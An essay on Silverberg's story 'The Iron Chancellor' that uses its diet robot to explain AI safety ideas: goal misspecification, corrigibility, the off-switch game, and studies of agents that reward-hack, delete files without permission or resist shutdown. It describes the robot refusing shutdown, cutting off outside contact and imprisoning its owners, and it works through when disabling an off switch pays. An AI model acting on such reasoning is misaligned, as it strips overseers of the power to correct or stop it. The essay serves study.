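# Robert Silverberg's "The Iron Chancellor": the diet robot that imprisoned its owners

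## The story, its publication and its readers

"The Iron Chancellor" is a comic science fiction story by the American writer Robert Silverberg. It appeared in the May 1958 issue of the magazine *Galaxy Science Fiction* and runs to 24 pages. A suburban family buys a robot cook to make them lose weight. They find the diet too strict and damage the robot while trying to reprogram it. The robot then locks them in the house and keeps reducing their weight, with no lower limit. The story ends with the family still captive, along with a repairman who had dropped in to check on them.

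### Silverberg and *Galaxy* in 1958

Silverberg was 23 when the issue came out and already one of the most productive writers in his field. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in its entry *Silverberg, Robert*, counts forty-nine science fiction stories by him in 1956 alone, work that won him a Hugo award as Most Promising New Author. Much of his writing in those years was piecework for *Amazing Stories* and *Fantastic*, produced at what the encyclopedia calls "assembly-line speed", under many pseudonyms and for a time with the writer Randall Garrett. In 1959, as the magazine market shrank, he nearly stopped writing science fiction for some years. "The Iron Chancellor" came near the end of this early period, and the novels that made his reputation came after about 1967.

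*Galaxy* was a better class of market. H. L. Gold, its editor since the first issue in 1950, had made it the home of satire about consumer society, and a story about a bargain kitchen appliance suited it well. The blurb above the title imitates an advertisement, urging families who cannot control their appetites to trade in the old robot cook. A real advertisement in the same issue, for Robert Heinlein's novel *The Door into Summer*, offered readers a future without menial labor, in which "Robots take care of all that."

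According to the e-book description on Hoopla, a library lending service, Silverberg recalls in his memoirs that Gold was delighted by his precocity but angry that he was willing to settle for speed and facility. Gold thought this story was strong, according to the same description, and was glad to have it when many of his regular contributors were drifting away.

Hoopla's description is less reliable on dates. It gives Silverberg's age as 22 when the story appeared, but he was born on 15 January 1935 and was already 23. Open Road Media's *The Iron Chancellor*, a sales page for the RosettaBooks e-book, gives 22 as his age when he *wrote* it, which is quite possible if he finished it before his birthday. Hoopla also dates "Blaze of Glory", his first story for *Galaxy*, to 1956 but places it only a year before this one. The contents list at PaperBackSwap gives 1957, which fits the one-year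 gap.

### The plot

The Carmichaels live in an expensive, unneighborly suburb in about 2061. Sam, an executive at Normandy Trust, is overweight, as are his wife Ethel, their seventeen-year-old daughter Myra and their sixteen-year-old son Joey, who considers himself a robot mechanic. One Tuesday in November, Sam stops at a robot shop on the way home and in less than ten minutes buys a new roboservitor, a robot that plans, cooks and serves meals. It costs 2,995 credits, less 75 for trading in Jemima, the worn-out robot cook it will replace. The family's butler, an older robot called Clyde, has mixed Sam's evening Martini for almost twenty years.

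A repairman named Robinson delivers the roboservitor that evening. It stands seven feet high, runs on treads and speaks in a mellow bass. Robinson shows Sam the feature that sold it, the "reducing monitors". The owner enters each person's present weight and desired weight, and the robot works out the calories and the menus. Sam draws up a table of figures and Joey feeds it in. When the robot asks whether it should begin at once, Sam tells it to start at breakfast the next day.

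Breakfast is one slice of thinly buttered toast and black coffee. By the time Sam sits down, Joey has named the robot Bismarck, after "a famous 19th-century German dictator" known as the Iron Chancellor. Sam thinks the name is silly but soon uses it himself. Joey's history is a little loose, since Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany, was a chancellor who served under an emperor. Kaiser Wilhelm II forced him out in 1890, but the Carmichaels fail to get rid of their robot.

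For three days Bismarck is overbearing. It hands Sam a printed menu for his lunch at the office, alters Clyde's circuits so that the butler will not serve the Martini, and takes over the shopping from Ethel. It turns up behind Sam's chair just as he and Joey are about to raid the lemon pie. But it still behaves as a servant, going down to the basement when Sam sends it there and coming back when he calls. On the third day Sam throws away his lunch menu and eats six courses with two colleagues. That evening he decides that the robot is overdoing things and tells Joey to change its program. Bismarck begs him to reconsider but does not resist when Joey opens its chest.

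While working from page 167 of the instruction manual, Joey drops a wrench inside the robot, causing a short circuit that changes its behavior. Bismarck slams its chest shut and refuses Sam's order to shut itself off. It destroys the family's means of calling for help and reverses the privacy field, a force barrier that normally protects the people in the house, so that they can't leave. It then wishes them good night and tells them when breakfast will be.

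The imprisonment has lasted six days when help arrives. In that time Bismarck puts force barriers around the food and the liquor, and sends Sam's resignation to his employer with a transmitter it has built using Joey's reference books. Its menus narrow to the same toast, salad, steak and peas every day. When Sam and Joey try to overpower it, it carries them gently to the couch and asks them not to try again, since it might hurt them. Sam has one moment of hope, when the bathroom scale shows that he has reached his target weight. Bismarck replies that it has a record of an order to reduce him but none of an end point (the story uses the Latin "terminus ad quem"). Joey guesses that the accident erased it.

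Robinson walks in through the front door a few minutes later. He was in the neighborhood, nobody had answered the bell, and a reversed privacy field does not stop people from entering. He freezes the robot with a pocket device, looks inside and finds two faults. The accident has shorted out the obedience filters, which make a robot accept orders, and fused the purpose-nodes, which hold its sense of its function. Silverberg doesn't explain either part further, and both are comic inventions like the "equilibriator" on Joey's canoe. Still, the reader learns that Bismarck lost its readiness to obey and, at the same time, became far too attached to its job.

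Robinson is thrilled by what he sees as a breakthrough in robotics, and he switches Bismarck back on to watch it work before the family can stop him. A moment later, Bismarck takes Robinson's tools and seals the house again. Sam, by now past caring, offers Robinson the guest bedroom, and the story ends with him saying, "I hope you like toast and black coffee for breakfast."

### Reprints, a revision and a radio play

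The story stayed in print for decades. Author Wars' *The Iron Chancellor*, a bibliographical listing, traces it from *Galaxy* to two Silverberg collections, the ten-story Ballantine paperback *Needle in a Timestack* (November 1966) and *The Cube Root of Uncertainty* (1970). Silverberg also chose it for *Beyond Control* (1972), an anthology he edited.

Other editors classified the story in different ways. Isaac Asimov, Martin H. Greenberg and George R. R. Martin included it in *The Science Fiction Weight-Loss Book* (1983), whose contents list at Worlds Without End also includes H. G. Wells's "The Truth About Pyecraft" and Orson Scott Card's "Fat Farm". It was reprinted in *Hunger for Horror* in 1988, and a longer list at Author Wars adds an anthology called *Machines That Kill*. All of these labels more or less fit, because the story treats dieting as comedy, and its horror is that the robot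 has no reason to end the diet before the family dies.

A revised version came out in 1977 as "The Weight Watcher", in a Reader's Digest anthology edited by Judith Hatch. The new title puns on Weight Watchers, a slimming organization founded in 1963, after Silverberg wrote the original.

According to the *X Minus One* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, NBC adapted the story for radio in 1973 in the hope of reviving that series. *X Minus One* had broadcast 126 half-hour science fiction plays between 1955 and 1958, ending in the year "The Iron Chancellor" appeared. It partnered first with the magazine *Astounding* and from February 1956 with *Galaxy*, and the great majority of its stories came from those two magazines. The revival failed, though repeats of the old episodes continued for some time during a nostalgia boom for radio drama.

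The main sign of Silverberg's own opinion of the story is that he included it in *To Be Continued*. He has never let anyone collect all of his early work, and Hachette's *To Be Continued* describes the book as the first of nine volumes holding the stories he wants on "the permanent shelf". Telltale Books' *The Iron Chancellor* dates the hardcover to November 2006. Silverberg introduces each story, and Fantasy Literature's *The Collected Stories of Robert Silverberg Volume One* recommends the introductions to anyone who likes memoir, since he uses them to talk about his life, his craft and the editors he sold to. The reviewer, a college teacher, names nine stories from the volume as candidates for the classroom, but "The Iron Chancellor" is not among them.

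### Kuttner and Sheckley

Both e-book descriptions cite Henry Kuttner's Gallegher stories and Robert Sheckley's stories about the firm AAA Ace as influences. This is the publisher's judgment, and neither description quotes Silverberg in support of it, but the likeness is easy to see.

Gallegher is an inventor who does his best work drunk and cannot remember it when sober. In "The Proud Robot" (1943) he wakes to find that he has built a transparent robot that ignores his orders and admires itself in the mirror. He cannot control it until he works out that he made it to open beer cans. The problem in Silverberg's story is nearly the opposite, since Bismarck becomes unmanageable because it is too sure of its purpose.

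Sheckley is closer. His AAA Ace stories follow two partners in a struggling planetary decontamination business who keep acquiring equipment they do not understand. In "The Laxian Key" (1954), one of them buys a bargain machine that produces an endless supply of gray powder, and they cannot turn it off without a key they do not have. A regular reader of *Galaxy* in 1958 would have known this pattern of a cheap machine that does one thing and cannot be stopped. Silverberg added a machine that talks back, with perfect manners, and believes it is doing its owners good.

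### What reviewers made of it

Barry Gillam reviewed the 1970 collection *The Cube Root of Uncertainty* for *SF Commentary* in 1971, according to Author Wars. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes *SF Commentary* as an Australian fanzine that Bruce Gillespie ran from Melbourne. John Bowles covered the collection in the spring 1972 issue of *Vector*, the journal of the British Science Fiction Association.

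More recent reviewers, who read the story in the collection *Needle in a Timestack*, disagree about it. Fantasy Literature's *Needle in a Timestack by Robert Silverberg* calls it "one of the very best" in a book it considers free of filler, and praises its wit and bleak ending. A 2012 review on Science Fiction Ruminations gives it 2.75 out of 5, "Average", well below its ratings for the collection's stories about televised pain and legally enforced loneliness.

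The two reviews also describe different plots. In the Fantasy Literature review, a short circuit causes the robot to lock the family in. In the other, there is no accident, and "Slowly, the robot takes its task to the extreme". The magazine text matches the Fantasy Literature version. Bismarck does become stricter during the first three days, which may be what the second reviewer remembered, but it locks nobody in and disobeys no order to shut down until the wrench falls. The e-book descriptions also leave out the accident. Open Road Media writes that the scheme goes "awry as the robot assumes totalitarian control" but doesn't explain how. Anyone who knows the story only from such summaries will think it is about a machine that carried out its instructions too well. In the text, the robot is a nuisance while it follows its instructions, and it imprisons its owners after they break it.

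A smaller disagreement concerns the characters. Hoopla's description praises Silverberg for handling them "without stereotype". The 2016 review *‘Needle in a Time Stack’ (1966) by Robert Silverberg*, from the University of Sydney, finds the "tyrannical robot diet enforcer" amusing but complains that women in these stories never act for themselves, and that the dieting husband's wife is only a chorus to his tenor. The complaint is mostly fair, since Ethel crochets through the crisis and Myra weeps over her figure. But after the lockdown, Myra is the first to suggest switching the robot off, and Ethel sees that the family's costly seclusion has made the house a perfect prison.

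No known AI safety paper or book cites the story, and its reviewers and publishers treat it as comedy, satire or horror without mentioning AI safety. Present-day readers may well recognize problems that AI safety researchers now study, such as a badly specified goal or a machine that resists being switched off, but nothing suggests that the researchers got them from Silverberg.

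## What the robot was told to do and what it did

Sam Carmichael told the robot when to stop. On its first evening in the house, he drew up a table of each family member's weight and the weight each hoped to reach in three months.

| | Present weight (lb) | Target (lb) | Loss (lb) | Loss per week over 13 weeks (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 192 | 180 | 12 | 0.9 |
| Ethel | 145 | 125 | 20 | 1.5 |
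| Myra | 139 | 120 | 19 | 1.5 |
| Joey | 189 | 175 | 14 | 1.1 |

The plan is modest. By the usual rule of thumb, a pound of body fat stores about 3,500 calories, so to lose 12 pounds in three months Sam had to cut 42,000 calories, or roughly 460 a day. Clyde, the butler, says gin has a hundred calories an ounce. Sam could have made most of the daily cut by giving up his nightly Martini and the plum tarts.

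It is unclear whether anyone told the robot about the three months. Robinson mentions no date when he explains the reducing monitors. The robot does call its program a "schedule", which may mean that Joey entered one. If he didn't, nothing in its instructions gave it a reason to go slowly.

### Before the accident

Bismarck carries out the order for three days, and the trouble comes from everything Sam left out of it. Sam likes cream and sugar in his coffee, soft-boiled eggs, and well-done steak, but Bismarck serves him black coffee, no eggs at breakfast, and rare steak, which its dietetic theories favor. On the first day Sam eats lunch in a cheap automated cafeteria two blocks from his usual restaurant, with his collar turned up so that nobody from the office will see him. Bismarck also does Ethel's shopping and fills the larder with wheat germ and protein bread. When Sam orders Clyde, the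 butler, to mix a Martini anyway, the order conflicts with Clyde's altered circuits and nearly burns him out.

Bismarck knows its owners' tastes, but nothing in its order requires it to consider them. Robinson copied the old cook's recipes into the new robot, and when Sam asks whether it found his cream and sugar there, it answers "Of course, sir" and tells him that he must learn to do without.

AI safety researchers use the term goal misspecification for giving a machine an objective that differs from what its owner wants. The Carmichaels wanted to be thinner and to keep enjoying dinner, but they entered only the first wish. The mistake is ordinary and, at this stage, reversible. On the first night of the diet, Sam tells the family that they can always adjust the programming, and he has good reason to think so until the wrench falls.

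### Twelve pounds in nine days

The diet begins on a Wednesday, and the accident happens that Friday evening. Six days later, on about the ninth day of the diet, Sam weighs himself and is down to 180 pounds. He has lost 12 pounds in nine days, when the plan allowed three months for that loss. His rate is 1.3 pounds a day instead of the planned 0.13.

Sam could not have lost 12 pounds of fat in nine days, even by eating nothing. That would take a shortfall of about 4,700 calories a day, which is more than most office workers burn. A good part of the loss would have to be water.

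Bismarck was probably making Myra lose weight much too fast even before the accident damaged it. The day after the accident, she says that she has lost five pounds in four days, and three of those days came before the wrench fell. She is in tears and may be exaggerating, but the rate she reports is six times the planned one.

The robot's behavior did change in other ways that Friday. Before it was damaged, it allowed Sam cocktails on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, and its breakfast rule covered only three days of the week. Afterward, it walls off the bar and serves the same meals every day. It doesn't end the diet even when it reads Sam's weight as 179 pounds 11 ounces, five ounces under his target.

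Joey guesses that the short circuit erased that part of the tape, and the text gives this some support. The last step he reads aloud from the manual is to turn a dial, "thereby opening the taping compartment", and the wrench falls at that moment. But Robinson later looks into the same chest and reports two faults, neither of them a damaged tape, though he may not have checked the tape. Joey, who fed in the figures on the first evening, may also never have entered the targets properly, leaving the robot with no end point from the start. The family could not have ruled this out by watching the robot.

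### Two goals that agree until 180

The robot's goal might be to bring Sam's weight, *w*, as close to 180 as possible, which a programmer could write as minimizing |*w* − 180|. Or its goal might be to make *w* as small as possible.

As long as Sam weighs 180 or more, the distance is *w* − 180. Subtracting a constant never changes which of two outcomes scores lower, so every meal that serves the first goal serves the second equally well. Below 180 the distance becomes 180 − *w*, which grows as he loses weight, so a meal that serves the first goal works against the second.

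| Sam's weight | Distance from 180 | To minimize the distance | To minimize the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 lb | 12 lb | reduce him | reduce him |
| 181 lb | 1 lb | reduce him | reduce him |
| 179 lb 11 oz | 5 oz | feed him | reduce him |
| 170 lb | 10 lb | feed him | reduce him |

Sam has a third version of the goal in mind when he tells the robot that it is finished with him so long as he doesn't gain any more weight. He wants it to bring him down to 180 pounds and then leave him alone, which is the same as minimizing any excess over 180. This goal also matches the other two as he drops from 192 to 180.

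So eight days of toast and lettuce give no evidence about which goal Bismarck has. More patient observation or better scales would not have helped. The family would have had to read the tape, ask the robot what it planned to do at 180, or test it on a case where the goals called for different meals. If Sam had entered a target of 195 on the first evening, a robot trying to close the gap between his weight and the target would have served him second helpings. Sam first asks the robot about its plans on the ninth day, and it answers truthfully.

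Minimizing weight is an alarming goal because it has no lower limit. Sam predicts that he will weigh 170 pounds next month, then 160, and finally about 88. At ten pounds a month, he would reach 88 in about nine months. At the rate of the first nine days, he would get there in less than ten weeks, although a starving body loses weight more slowly as it shrinks.

### Is Bismarck literal-minded?

Readers might naturally see the robot as a genie, a servant that grants a wish exactly as spoken. Two years after the story appeared, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener applied that old idea to real machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He pointed out that many tales assume magic to be "literal-minded". In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", for example, a man wishes for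 £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

Wiener thought that automation could produce the same result without magic. He warned that if people start a machine they cannot interrupt in time, "the purpose put into the machine" has to be the one they actually want. His closest example to Bismarck is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him.

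The factory does resemble the damaged robot, since both keep producing more of something that was welcome only up to a point. But Sam wrote down a limit, and the factory owner never asked for one. Wiener also worried that machines act too fast for people to notice the mistake, but Sam notices by the third day.

Bismarck's conduct doesn't look much like literal obedience either. Sam's order was a list of weights. The robot turns it into rules about cocktails, a menu for the office and a new program for the butler, while a servant who followed it literally would have cooked the meals and left the Martini alone. For the first three days, one could still say that the robot is literal about its goal and inventive about how to reach it. That reading fails after the accident, when Sam gives the robot an unambiguous order to shut itself off, which a literal-minded servant would have obeyed.

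The robot does keep citing health. It says extra weight harms "every vital organ in the body", and it sends the family to bed by eleven for the same reason. But it never uses health to decide when the diet should stop. When Sam comes to it haggard and at his target weight, a machine that cared about his organs would look at him, but Bismarck ignores what he says and checks its tapes. It finds no end point there and continues the diet, treating its incomplete record as final.

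### Bostrom's paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the genie problem its modern name, "perverse instantiation", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means that a machine achieves its goal in a way its makers never imagined and would hate. John Danaher's account of the book for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, gives the example of an AI that, to make people smile, paralyzes their faces into a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid it to touch the facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom accepts that such a machine might fully understand what people meant, but its goal would still be the smile, much as Bismarck's goal is the family's weight rather than the cream and sugar.

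The idea is older than its name. Katja Grace mentions genies and King Midas in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a guide for an online reading group, and traces the idea's use for intelligent machines to the 1947 science fiction story "With Folded Hands".

Bostrom also argues that a finite target does not by itself make a machine stop. Suppose an AI has to make a million paperclips and has apparently made them. A sensible reasoner never puts the chance of a miscount at exactly zero, so making a few more always slightly raises the chance that the target has been met. An AI with no other goal therefore has no reason to stop.

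The same argument applies to the bathroom scale. Suppose Sam's target survived on the tape as "180 or less", and the robot's reading of his weight has a typical error of one pound. At 179 pounds 11 ounces, the chance that he has reached the target is only about 62 percent. At 177 it is about 99.9 percent. At 175 it is even higher, but it never reaches 100, so a robot designed only to raise it would keep cutting his meals. A goal of minimizing the distance from 180 would be safer for Sam, because overshooting would count against the robot, though the robot might still weigh him all day.

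People disagree about how far this applies to real machines. Several readers in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12* object that sensible minds, like people, settle for a result that is good enough, and that nobody would pay the electricity bill of a machine that couldn't do so. Bostrom considers building in such a threshold, for instance by letting the AI stop at 95 percent confidence, but he replies that it might still reach 95 percent by a method no human would choose. Danaher, writing for IEET, admits that he doesn't know what to make of so many remote possibilities.

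Bismarck continues the diet because it no longer has a target weight at which to stop, not because it is unsure what Sam weighs, which it reports to the ounce.

### AI agents that pass the test and miss the point

Researchers can now count cases of goal misspecification. They mostly study AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. The problem is usually called reward hacking, which means satisfying the automated check on a task without doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects such cases and concludes that experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most of the objectives they write.

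The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For 20 models, it measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

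How often agents cheat depends heavily on the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) deliberately planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and seven leading agents took them in 57.1 percent of runs, often after recognizing that the result was invalid. Prompts about validity lowered the figure by only 6.2 percentage points. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated in the first round.

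Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that every AI model it examined tried to cheat on some of the hacking exercises. It found no clear trend as models became more capable, and suspects that the details of training matter more than capability.

Bismarck never fakes a result, and Sam does lose the weight, so most of this cheating is unlike anything the robot does. A robot that cheated this way would adjust the Carmichaels' bathroom scale to read 180. One case that Faisal describes from Gray Swan's test is closer to Bismarck's first three days. An agent ordered to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent's order didn't cover the other team's needs, just as Sam's order to Bismarck didn't cover his Martini.

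Compaction in AI systems is a better match for the erased tape. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the software around it periodically replaces the record so far with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. The experiment used a single open-weight model, but the researchers also tested several summarizing methods on a wider set of instructions of this kind and found that the summaries kept only 17 percent of them on average.

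In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They found that compaction summaries lost instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. They explain that an agent can recover much of the task from its own files, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Bismarck's tape similarly keeps the order to reduce weight but loses the limit. His fault followed an accident with a dropped wrench, whereas compaction can cause this kind of loss during routine maintenance.

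Wang and colleagues partly fixed the problem by repeating the instruction after compaction, which cut the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. Sam tries the same remedy when he reminds Bismarck about the 180 pounds, but it fails because the accident also damaged the parts that would have made the robot take his word.

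## Why the robot refuses to be switched off

On the Friday of the accident, the Carmichaels try to stop Bismarck twice within a few minutes. The first time, it pleads with Sam to keep its "scheduling unaltered". Sam says he would rather cut his own throat, and the robot lets Joey open its chest.

After the wrench falls, Sam orders the robot to shut itself off, and it replies, "I cannot serve you if I am shut off." Sam says he doesn't want it to serve him, but this has no effect.

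Even before the accident, the robot believes that a new program would be bad for the family, but it only argues the point, and Sam is free to ignore it. After the accident, it acts on that belief.

### The takeover

Bismarck first stops Sam from calling Robinson, the repairman. As Sam goes to the phone with Robinson's card, the robot takes it from his hand, tears it up and pushes the pieces into the disposal unit. Joey says he will call the police, so Bismarck blocks the door and reverses the privacy field. It pulls out the telephone, darkens the windows and breaks off the stud that controls them, which leaves the family no way to call or signal for help. Finally it destroys the instruction manual, where Joey had found the steps for reprogramming the robot.

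During the night Bismarck prepares for a long stay. It puts force barriers around the kitchen and the bar to protect the diet, and another around the controls of the privacy field so that Joey can't undo the reversal. It gets Sam's office number from a reluctant Clyde and uses its homemade transmitter to resign from Sam's job on his behalf, so that nobody at the office will look for him. When Myra suggests the next day that the office might eventually phone or send a rescue party, Bismarck tells her there is no danger of that. It has also told Sam's bank to handle his taxes and investments, presumably so that no unpaid bill brings anyone to the house. A barrier in the basement keeps the family away from the electronic equipment. The doorbell stops working too, although Silverberg never says whether the robot is responsible.

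By the third day the robot has also shielded its own body. When Sam grabs its arms so that Joey can open its chest, Joey can't get within an inch of it.

Only the barriers around the food and drink have much to do with dieting. Nearly everything else keeps the robot running or keeps the family within its reach.

It does all this without injuring anyone by force. It gently detaches Sam from the front door and handles him and Joey just as carefully after the struggle on the third day. Perhaps a rule against violence survived the short circuit, but if so, it doesn't cover starvation.

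### You can't serve dinner if you're dead

Bismarck wants to stay on because it has a job to do. It never says that it wants to live, and in theory the job alone is enough reason for a robot to resist being switched off.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the general argument in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk based on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It chooses whatever actions will best achieve that goal. It can't play chess if it is turned off, so it will try to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. It will also protect its goal from being changed, since it would play less chess if it had a different goal. And it will try to acquire resources, because they help with almost any goal.

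Omohundro says his argument applies whatever the machine's goal is and however it works. If the goal is slimming instead of chess, the argument predicts most of what Bismarck does. The robot refuses to shut down, forbids "further meddling with my program-tapes", and takes control of the kitchen, the basement and Joey's reference books.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, quotes the line. Bismarck gives Sam almost the same explanation in Silverberg's 1958 story.

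Omohundro's argument applies even to a machine that nobody has programmed to preserve itself, although some people have replied that such a machine will not resist being switched off. The machine does have to be able to foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it. Jemima, the Carmichaels' old cook, could only announce dinner and warn them about hot soup plates, so she would have been no trouble to switch off even with the same goal as Bismarck.

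The argument also shows only that the robot has a reason to resist, which something else may outweigh. Bismarck has the same reason before the accident, and it still lets Joey open its chest.

### Corrigibility

Researchers call the quality that Bismarck loses corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four things that it requires at a minimum:

1. The machine tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
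2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Before the accident, Bismarck passes the first test, though grudgingly. It does well on the second throughout the story, because it tells the family plainly what it has done and why, even when the news is terrible. A possible exception is the resignation that Sam's employer receives, which Sam never wrote. Bismarck fails the third test as soon as the falling wrench breaks its obedience filters. The filters are a safety measure, and a corrigible robot would have asked Sam to call Robinson when they broke.

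Bismarck has a problem on the fourth test even before the accident, because it reprograms Clyde. Bismarck didn't build Clyde, which is an old machine, but Sam still loses control of Clyde as a result. He can still correct Bismarck itself at this point.

Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that people could simply stop the AI systems of the day when they found a bug. Today's leading models still usually stop when told to, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the seven examined did so every time.

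In the 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues also warn against a design very like Bismarck's. They think it unwise to build a machine that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", just as it would be unwise to fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. Before the accident, Bismarck is such a machine, because it wants to keep its program but its obedience filters hold it back. Once a dropped wrench disables the filters, nothing restrains the resistance that was already there.

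One alternative is to reward the robot for shutting down. Suppose that Bismarck scores 10 points for continuing the diet and expects Sam to press an off button. If it gets only 5 points for shutting down when Sam presses the button, it gains by hiding the button. If it gets 15, it gains by making Sam press it, perhaps by serving inedible food. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in a more general model. At 10 points the robot is indifferent, which is safer. But an indifferent robot would have no reason to protect the button or to mention that Joey had broken it.

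### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for a robot that would actually prefer to keep its off switch working. Their robot wants whatever is good for its owner but is unsure what that is. The owner has a better idea but can't write it down completely. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act without asking, which includes disabling the switch.
- It can switch itself off.
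- It can announce its plan and defer to the owner, who either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Put Bismarck in this game with some invented numbers. It thinks there is a 0.8 probability that continuing the diet is worth +10 to Sam, and a 0.2 probability that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot carries on regardless, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If it defers, and Sam judges correctly, he allows the diet when it is good for him and stops it when it is bad. The expected value is then

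0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Deferring is worth twice as much because the robot learns something from Sam's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the other options, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad.

Now suppose the robot is certain the diet is worth +10. If Sam is a perfect judge, deferring to him also yields 10, so the robot gains nothing by deferring. If it expects Sam to stop a good diet 30 percent of the time, deferring is worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

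| What the robot believes about the diet | What it expects of Sam | Carry on | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably good (0.8), maybe bad (0.2) | Always judges correctly | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Probably good (0.8), maybe bad (0.2) | Wrong 30% of the time, either way | 4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Certainly good | Always judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Certainly good | Stops a good diet 30% of the time | 10 | 0 | 7 |

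The second row shows that Sam doesn't have to be a perfect judge. If the robot has real doubts about the diet, it should defer to him unless he is wrong more than a third of the time. A robot with no doubts should override him if he ever makes a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same danger, a robot that is too certain of what its owner wants and knows the owner to be irrational.

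Bismarck locks the door because the family are "obviously not to be trusted to keep to the diet", and it has some evidence. It knows about Sam's six-course lunch, and on the first evening it caught him about to eat lemon pie moments after he had forbidden Joey to have any. Because Bismarck is sure the diet is good, it sees Sam's order to shut down as another lapse.

Such a robot would sometimes be right to refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Bismarck treats its owner, a second-level executive at Normandy Trust, like that toddler. Whether it could be justified in overriding him is a moral question, but its certainty would be a mistake in any case, because its tape sets no end point for the diet, which will eventually kill him.

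The robot in the game is also built differently from Bismarck. It has no separate obedience filters that a wrench could short out, and it lets its owner switch it off because it expects a better result that way. An accident could still ruin it by making it overconfident, which is roughly what fused purpose-nodes would do.

A robot can also be too unsure of what its owners want to be useful. Sam would soon tire of one that asked permission before buttering each slice of toast. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers need to represent this uncertainty accurately, because a robot becomes hard to correct if it has too little and ineffective if it has too much.

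Their game also assumes that the owner knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops that assumption and shows that a robot may then do best to act without asking, even if its owner is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, an assistant has a program for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the program is for the old or the new version of the owner's operating system, but only the owner knows which version is running. Running the wrong program does little harm if it is for the old version, but crashes the computer if it is for the new one. The assistant does best to run a program for the old version without asking and defer to the owner only when the program is for the new version. This gives an average payoff of 1.75, compared with 1 if the assistant always defers.

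In the Carmichael household, too, the robot and the humans know different things. Bismarck can detect what Sam ate for lunch and weigh him to the ounce, but Sam knows better than Bismarck how hungry and miserable he is. A well-designed robot might reasonably choose the vegetables by itself, but it would still need to ask Sam whether to continue the diet.

### What if the robot has learned enough?

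A serious objection to relying on the robot's doubts is that it may resolve them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have pressed this objection against Russell's approach. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute and prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

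The post describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It doesn't know the color, so it has a reason to listen to people, but only until it asks them and learns that the answer is red. Then it goes ahead with red paperclips. A diet robot could do much the same. If it were certain that the family should lose weight forever and unsure only how they liked their steak, it would take Sam's shouting as information about the steak. Once it learned that he prefers his steak well done, it would cook it that way and continue to starve him.

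The robot might resist being switched off even before it has finished learning. If it can foresee that it will eventually know all it needs to, its best plan is to avoid a shutdown now, keep watching the family, and act later.

Russell replies that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out all the better ones at the start. An AI that began with a wide range of possibilities would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. Even if its final estimate of what people want were slightly off, people would probably still do far better than they could without it. Yudkowsky answers that an AI doesn't need to be certain to stop learning; it will stop when further evidence isn't worth the trouble. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would leave it far from what they want.

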